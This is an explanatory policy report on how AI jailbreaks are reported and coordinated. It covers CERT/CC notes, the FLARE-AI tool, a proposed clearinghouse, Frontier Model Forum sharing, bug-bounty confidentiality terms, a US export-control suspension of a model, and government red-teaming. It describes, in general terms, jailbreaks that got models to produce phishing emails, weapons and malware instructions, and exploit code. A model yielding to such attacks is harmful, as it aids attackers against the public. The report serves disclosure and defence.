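Suppose a researcher in Portugal finds a jailbreak that gets three companies' models to write convincing phishing emails to bank customers. She opens FLARE-AI, which takes her through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions. She answers that the flaw has not already caused harm, that somebody with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If she had answered yes to the last question, the form would have stopped and directed her to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime.

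Her answers make this a vulnerability report. If criminals had already sent the emails, it would be a security incident.

In the second step, she can leave her contact details or stay anonymous. She names the three models, their versions and how she accessed them. The form finds the companies' usage policies so she can mark the rules the answers may have broken. She chooses the type of harm from a list, describes the problem and judges how serious it is. Because she said an attacker could use the flaw, the form also includes a question about what access the attacker would need. She can add instructions for reproducing the result, attach evidence and say when she intends to publish.

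In the last step, FLARE-AI produces a report that other organisations' software can read. By default the server keeps no copy, so she can download the report without sending it to anyone. She can also choose from a list of suggested recipients, which would include the three developers and CERT/CC, and the system converts the report into each recipient's format. She might still have to write to some of them herself. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said at the launch, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

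If a researcher sends a report to CERT/CC, it enters VINCE, the centre's online system for handling software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security incidents review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build on their models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, said that they can also look for the same weakness in other companies' products, which individual reporters rarely do, and issue CVE identifiers and public notes. A phishing jailbreak is more likely to receive a note than a CVE identifier, given the CVE programme's advice on ways around detectors.

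FLARE-AI leaves whoever receives a report to check it, grade it and manage the embargo. It can keep technical details out of public databases, but nobody sets a common publication date unless a coordinator takes the case. It is also too early to know whether the system helps. Longpre and colleagues leave future research to measure whether people report more flaws and whether developers respond faster.

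### Two cases at CERT/CC

CERT/CC already does much of what the proposed centre would do, and it accepts reports of both kinds of problem that NVIDIA would separate. In early 2025 it listed notes on jailbreaks alongside notes on bugs in PandasAI and PyTorch Lightning, two AI software tools.

Kuzsmar (CERT/CC also uses the spelling Kuszmar) had reported an earlier jailbreak to CERT/CC before the one that worked on eight services. The earlier one affected only ChatGPT and gave access to instructions for making weapons, drugs and malware. According to SC Media, Kuzsmar found it in November 2024 and turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI had referred Kuzsmar to its bug bounty platform.

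A researcher who could not get an answer from OpenAI alone got one within weeks through a coordinator, CERT/CC. CERT/CC reproduced the attack, notified OpenAI on 16 December, and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025) 45 days later, on 30 January. By then OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and a spokesperson thanked the researcher.

The case with many companies went less well. CERT/CC's note on it covers two jailbreaks, Kuzsmar's and another from Jacob Liddle that worked on seven of the same eight services. DeepSeek responded three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. When CERT/CC last revised the note, four days after publication, it had no statement from the other six companies, though some of them may have acted without making one. The note names Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified. CERT/CC may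 have reached Microsoft some other way. If it did not, it failed to notify one of the largest companies concerned, though telling everyone is a coordinator's main purpose.

CERT/CC published a general description of both attacks although its own record did not show that most of the companies had stopped them. It rated the attacks as low in severity on their own, which may be why it was willing to publish. Publishing would have been much harder to justify for a jailbreak that helped people make a biological weapon.

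*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argued that universal jailbreaks of leading models are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". That is true if the jailbreak is also transferable. A jailbreak that unlocks every kind of harmful answer from one company's model but does not work on other companies' models is mainly that company's problem, and a coordinator is less useful.

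### The clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse with a broader role than CERT/CC's. It would take in jailbreak reports all year round, grade them, coordinate the response and reward the people who found them. The Portuguese researcher could have reported anonymously to FLARE-AI, but the clearinghouse would have required her to prove who she was first, presumably because some of the material it received would be dangerous.

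The clearinghouse would grade her jailbreak against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers. If the answers appeared serious enough, outside specialists would check them, since a chatbot can give weapon instructions that sound right but do not work. The clearinghouse would then notify all three developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix. It could also help the developers share defences, for example by hosting a common set of examples for training their classifiers.

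When the embargo ended, the researcher could publish her work under her own name and collect a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks found in each model and how long the developer took to fix them. Customers could use these figures to compare companies, which they cannot do with CERT/CC's notes.

Until such a body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to publish its own grading rubric, keep its reporting programme open all year and narrow the programme's confidentiality terms. Ideally, a reporter who disagreed with a grade could also appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in its published statistics. This appeal process has a similar purpose to Cattell and colleagues' panel, but it puts pressure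 on the developer through its reputation.

### Paying for it and getting developers to join

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say who would fund the bounties but not who would pay the staff, who may well cost more than the bounties. Prizes at DEF CON averaged $37 per submitted report, while every report that passed the first check needed an expert's time. FLARE-AI could add to this workload, because an easier form brings in more reports, including weak ones and duplicates. McGregor and colleagues suggest ranking submitters by their record, as bug bounty platforms do. That would save time, but a newcomer with an important finding might wait longer, and anonymous submitters would be hard to rank.

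The bounties would also have to compete with private programmes. If the clearinghouse paid much less than OpenAI's top reward of $50,000, researchers with the most dangerous findings would have good reason to go to OpenAI instead, and other developers might never hear about the flaws.

If developers paid for the clearinghouse, it would depend on the companies whose failures it graded. Government funding would avoid that problem but might make foreign companies wary. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC is only one case, but it shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes answer an American-sponsored coordinator.

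No developer would have to take part. A coordinator can still write to a company that has not joined, as CERT/CC wrote to X, and can warn the other developers even if that company does not reply. It cannot make the company contribute money, share data or fix anything. In software, a coordinator's strongest leverage is the threat of publication, because customers who learn of a vulnerability demand a patch. That threat is less credible for a serious jailbreak, because the coordinator would not want to help attackers by publishing the method.

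The clearinghouse's figures would be a partial substitute. It could report, without explaining how a jailbreak worked, that a company had left a severe one open for six months. This would put pressure on a company that sells to banks or hospitals, but probably less on one whose customers care little about safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask developers to say they will join a shared severity framework if their competitors do, so that none has to fear being the only company whose failures are public. Someone would still have to persuade enough developers to say so.

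### A store of working attacks

A body that received jailbreaks for every leading model would be an attractive target for spies and criminals, because a single break-in could reveal how to attack all of those models rather than just one developer's. The danger would be greatest during embargoes, when the attacks still worked, and would never end for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use.

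Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and it is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. This removes the central target, but a report sent to ten organisations is then held in ten places, and the least secure of them may be easier to break into than a well-guarded clearinghouse. FLARE-AI also encrypts reports in transit and can give developers fuller details than public databases receive.

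A clearinghouse could go further and delete the working prompts once every affected developer had reproduced the attack. That would leave less for anyone to steal, but it would also make the clearinghouse less useful. Cattell and colleagues want the examples behind each accepted report kept and retested on later versions, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. The developers could do that testing themselves, but outsiders would have to take their word for the result. The shared examples for training classifiers pose the same difficulty, since their resemblance to real attacks is what makes them useful to defenders.

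## The case for sharing attacks privately among developers

A store of working jailbreaks is dangerous to keep, so some developers conclude that very few people should have access to one. They would rather share attacks with one another in confidence than send them to an outside coordinator. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early statement of this idea, said that developers needed a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them, and compared that process to coordinated disclosure in software.

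### Why developers want privacy

Once a working jailbreak is published, attackers can use it immediately, while each affected developer still has to build and test a fix. In its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the full discoverability score to a technique that is already public and a score of zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Only the developer can retrain a model that runs on its own servers or change the classifiers around it, so on this view telling anyone else adds danger without speeding up the fix. The case for withholding the attack is weaker for companies that build applications on the model, since they can limit the damage while they wait for the fix.

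The developers are also competitors. A company that reports a jailbreak of its own model admits that its safeguards failed, and rivals, regulators or people suing the company could use that admission. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the incident reports that laws require. Companies would contribute less if a contribution to one channel triggered duties in the other.

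### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about attacks on their most advanced models. The members are the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in 2024. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections. The Forum had already shared such information less formally, for example by helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

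The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, other adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
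| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; acting autonomously |

The first category is much wider than the CVE programme's scope, so members can share a jailbreak without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability. But the Forum intends the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that helps someone design a biological weapon clearly qualifies, while one that produces phishing emails may be too ordinary, even if it works on every member's model.

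Suppose that Microsoft's testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a nerve agent. The agreement is voluntary, so Microsoft decides whether to share it. If it does, other members receive the method through the Forum's private channel. Google's safety staff could then try the jailbreak on Gemini, use it to improve a classifier, or generate artificial examples of it for further training. They could also use it to test later models or to plan for an incident. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security, so under that wording Google could not quote Microsoft's report in an advertisement.

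The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its public descriptions do not cover whether every member receives every item, how quickly, or whether a recipient must report whether the attack worked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, also described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

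### What the members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that during the first year of the agreement, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" requests in biology and cybersecurity, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned to share some tools that were too sensitive to publish.

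This is better evidence of sharing between rivals than Longpre's group had when it found little sign that developers pass reports on. But it comes from the organisation that runs the channel and is very general. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its web page on the channel, lists three public documents: the 2025 announcement, the February update and the May brief. None gives the number of jailbreaks shared, the number that worked on a second company's model, or the time recipients took to fix them. The May brief mentions "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" without describing any.

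Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified at a US House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) calls the channel a success and refers members of Congress to the February update for more detail. Most of the testimony is about what should come next. Meserole wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including those between individual developers and the US government, because building on established relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Meserole also wanted the channels to prioritize information that people could act on over volume, and asked for guidance on what competition and export law allow companies to share.

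The danger of publishing attacks does not explain the lack of figures, because an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from a statement that members had exchanged forty jailbreaks in a year and closed thirty of them within a month. Outsiders could use such a statement to judge whether the channel works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the channel heavily, and they ask for the extent of its use to be made public. The Forum has been more open about how to rate jailbreaks, and has put a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework out for comment until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

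### Sharing against the copying of models

The most specific public account of the channel in use concerns model copying rather than jailbreaks. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, and so obtains much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Companies commonly distil their own models. The three companies object to outsiders, especially in China, distilling their models on a large scale in breach of the terms of service.

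OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cited an anonymous source who said US officials estimate that the copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to cooperate against model copying. Each loses customers to cheap imitations, and a group that copies one company's model may well try to copy the others. Sharing signs of a copying campaign also reveals little about a company's own failings. Sharing a jailbreak is less attractive because it exposes a weakness in the company's own product, and much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public.

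There is also a safety argument against copying. Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. The companies may therefore have had motives other than money in the April episode. The episode shows that rivals will share when each stands to lose revenue, but it is weak evidence that they will share as readily when the only likely victims are members of the public.

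### Confidentiality in the biological bounties

The Forum's channel is for companies. An outsider who finds a dangerous jailbreak may have to accept one developer's confidentiality terms, which are strictest in reporting programmes that cover biological weapons.

In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions on biological safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a non-disclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI kept this requirement when it made the programme permanent in July.

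Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and sets the amount with an internal grading rubric. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes.

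If a participant discovers that a jailbreak of Claude also works on Gemini, they would apparently need Anthropic's consent before warning Google. Anthropic could warn Google itself, perhaps through the Forum, but the published terms don't require it to do so or to tell the participant whether it has. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its ordinary systems, asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately.

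### Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 30 June, along with a new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

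According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme does not pay. Anthropic already had similar terms for ordinary software bugs, under which it supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities at other companies. But that older policy excludes jailbreaks, and under it Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about a bug in its own systems.

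| Terms | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, biological | Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Publication | Covered by the NDA | Only with consent, even after a fix | After agreeing the timing |
| Telling other developers | No stated exception | No stated exception | Allowed |

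Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the government intervened, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks credibly, but it faced no such pressure over biology. Their explanation is plausible, but the risks also differ. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, so news of that jailbreak gave attackers little new help. Developers can also patch vulnerable software, whereas nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once they have spread. These differences could justify a longer embargo for biological jailbreaks, but they do not obviously justify stopping a finder from privately warning another developer.

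### Whether confidentiality protects the public or the company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the terms of the biological bounties do more for developers' reputations than for public safety. A finder must agree to keep the finding secret indefinitely or stay out of the programme, and many who stay out publish on X, where attackers can read the method before anyone has fixed the model. They also consider it legally unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on another company's model may report it to that company. The most dangerous jailbreaks may therefore reach only the developer that ran the bounty.

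Critics warn that the terms may drive away skilled testers. They cite mostly critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a person who was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A handful of comments cannot show how many capable people stay away. The companies could help answer this by publishing how many applicants withdraw when they see the agreement, though people who never apply are hard to count.

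The developers' best reply is that releasing an attack too early could do grave harm. If a researcher posted a biological jailbreak that still worked, an attacker could collect dangerous instructions within hours, and fixing the model later would not undo that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful answers, provided that finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and could inform governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

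There is a case for keeping the full prompts secret even after a fix, because an attack that no longer works on one model may work on another, or on an older open-weight copy. It seems much less dangerous for a researcher to say, months later, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took six weeks to fix it. Both companies' terms appear to forbid researchers from saying this without permission.

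### Developers outside the Forum

Private sharing protects only the users of the companies that take part. If a Forum member had found the jailbreak that David Kuzsmar reported to CERT/CC in 2025, it could have reached the makers of five of the eight affected services through the agreement, but the Forum would not have told DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither are most developers of open-weight models, though Meta, which is a member, has released such models.

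To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy advanced models at scale, has a record of commitment to safety and is willing to contribute, according to the Forum's *Membership*. These conditions make it easier for a developer to trust the companies with which it shares a working attack. But they may also exclude the companies whose safeguards most need improving.

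xAI is an example. In the tests behind *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each model and found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5. However, it also found 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google is a founding member of the Forum. Because the attacks combined techniques that were already public, Google did not need a private channel to learn of those techniques. Membership gives a company access to information, but the company still has to spend money and effort on using it.

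The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. Including xAI or Mistral would be easier than including DeepSeek, which OpenAI accuses of copying its models. Sharing with DeepSeek would mean giving working attacks on the members' own products to a company that at least one of them regards as an attacker. If the members did not share, DeepSeek's users would remain exposed to any jailbreak members had found and quietly fixed in their own models.

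## The case for telling governments first

When developers share attacks only with one another, a government learns of a dangerous jailbreak only if a company decides to report it. Supporters of telling governments first think some findings bear too directly on national security to leave that decision to companies. In June 2026 the US government acted on one such finding, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

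### Why a government might need to know first

A jailbreak that helps attackers break into banks or power companies endangers people who have never used the model. The developer can repair the model, but it cannot prosecute the attackers or order federal agencies to secure their networks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US response to Anthropic's Mythos models largely because attackers using them could threaten the global financial system.

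A government may also have secret intelligence that changes how serious a finding looks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that US officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the Fable 5 jailbreak. If they were right, a jailbreak that seemed minor to Anthropic was urgent. But Semafor said it was unclear how officials had reached this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. A developer cannot respond to secret evidence, or use it to fix a model, until officials share it.

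Developers also have a conflict of interest when they judge the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, because that judgement affects whether they withdraw a profitable product. Anthropic had filed papers for a public share offering only days before the Fable 5 dispute, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so it had a strong financial reason to consider the jailbreak minor. Its assessment may still have been right, but the conflict of interest is a reason to want a second assessment.

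### Fable 5 from release to return

Anthropic's relations with US security officials were already strained. In April it had given selected organisations an earlier model, Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix bugs in their own software before attackers found them. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration approved a later list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

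On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, went to the public. That day Xander Davies, who leads attack testing at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote that the institute's team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within hours the team had extracted malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days its jailbreak sometimes worked on multi-step tasks.

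Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the method got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

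On Friday 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

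Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department issued its order.

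### Three accounts of the order

Anthropic, the administration and Amazon have given different accounts of these events, partly through anonymous sources.

| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Administration officials | Amazon and people close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the release? | It gave explicit approval | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | No public comment |
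| Who reported the jailbreak? | Anthropic reviewed a report but gave no date for receiving it | A trusted partner of both sides | Amazon does not discuss its advice to governments |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No; it had 90 minutes and no details | Yes, after hours of talks | No public comment |
| How serious was it? | Minor, and other models could do the same | A threat to national security | Jassy was worried about all leading models |

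Press reports suggest that Amazon followed the usual order of disclosure and told the developer first. Herrera and Nolan write that it "promptly notified Anthropic", and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon went to Anthropic first. Amazon has not confirmed that it tested the model. If its researchers began testing after the release, as Herrera and Nolan's account implies, Anthropic had at most two days before the Treasury Secretary knew. By comparison, CERT/CC had given most developers in the Kuzsmar case seven weeks before publication. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon may have been answering that request.

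Whether Anthropic refused to act is harder to settle. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". In Sacks's account, the government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first insisted there was no real issue, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

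The two sides also disagree about Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and told Fortune that there had been no warning of a national security threat before the call. The two sides may have been counting different conversations.

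Both accounts are compatible with Amodei arguing that the bypass was narrow and declining to withdraw Fable 5 before the deadline. Officials could call that a refusal, and Anthropic could call it a request for evidence. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes, it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier, so it had little real choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it.

The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration.

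Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the Amazon report and reached a similar view. Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers had used only known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted bugs themselves, and that defenders need to use models in exactly this way. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report. Moussouris also would not have known about any secret intelligence.

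### Foreign and American defenders who lost access

The order applied to allies as well as adversaries. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had by then grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. Those with Mythos 5 lost it, although some early participants kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Two British members of parliament, Al Carns and Tom Tugendhat, said that hospitals and companies in Britain had been using Fable 5 when access was cut off. Tugendhat put the number in the dozens, but neither appears to have named the hospitals.

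Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU still had to set up secure arrangements, and ENISA did not yet have active access. After the order, ENISA learned that access was no longer possible, as Techzine reports in *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. According to a later Techzine report, ENISA received Mythos 5 after months of negotiations, but not the newer version 5.1.

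American defenders also lost access, so an order meant to protect US systems interrupted some of the work of securing them. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. The NSA's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses, had reportedly used Mythos through Glasswing and lost the authority to do so.

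### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mainly about using AI to defend computer systems and preparing for models that are good at hacking. It contains no procedure for reporting jailbreaks.

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse must coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities to keep participants from interfering with one another. It must also verify the vulnerabilities, help decide which to repair first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

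The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Gold Eagle was already receiving information about vulnerabilities and setting priorities for patching. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes it as a new option for companies that want to share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI models.

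Gold Eagle is therefore quite different from the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. A bug that a model finds in a hospital's record system belongs in Gold Eagle, even if somebody used a jailbreak to make the model look for it. But section 2(d) does not task Gold Eagle with grading the jailbreak, telling other developers about it or arranging its publication. The Amazon researchers' report would have given Gold Eagle little to do, because by Moussouris's account it described no new vulnerabilities in real code.

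Section 3 required several agencies to set up, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

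Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. Ten days later, the administration used its separate export-law powers against Anthropic. Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that Sacks had worked to keep licensing out of the order. Yet an official soon said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

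### What Anthropic promised

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and to notify "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response so the government can test them, and to share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic staff. It also said it would take part in the section 2(d) clearinghouse.

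These promises do not go as far as supporters of telling governments first might want. Anthropic would still investigate a jailbreak and decide for itself whether it was significant before notifying anyone. It gave no deadline, and it made the promises to the US government but no equivalent ones to Britain or the EU. If the promises had been in force in June, Anthropic could have classed the Amazon finding as minor and told no one without breaking them.

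In its statement on the order, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also gone to the government first about weaknesses outside AI models. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had told the US government about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in some of the cryptography protecting the internet.

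### Government testers and GPT-5.6 Sol

CAISI and AISI give governments a more routine way to learn about attacks. Developers let them test models before or around release, and their staff find jailbreaks and report them to the developer. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 lists separate cybersecurity evaluations by the two institutes. AISI says its purpose is to find risks before they reach the public. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

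The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026 shows how a finding passes from a government institute to a developer. OpenAI gave AISI much more information than an ordinary attacker would have: the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and immediate notice of which requests the classifiers had flagged. AISI attacked the model, reported the jailbreaks it found to OpenAI, and tested again after OpenAI made changes.

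AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published these findings, without the methods, in the system card it issued with the model.

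The finder, the developer and the public all benefited here. OpenAI could work on the jailbreaks before general release, and its customers learned that the safeguards could fail. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for the same model, so a customer who had seen only that result would have been too optimistic. However, OpenAI wrote the public account, which does not state how many jailbreaks AISI found or how long each repair took. It also does not mention whether AISI tried the jailbreaks on other companies' models or told those companies about them.

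OpenAI also showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, and it had told officials which partners were taking part. General release followed in July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the request arose from the same kind of cybersecurity concern as the Fable 5 order. But OpenAI had not yet released the model to the public, so nobody lost a service they were using.

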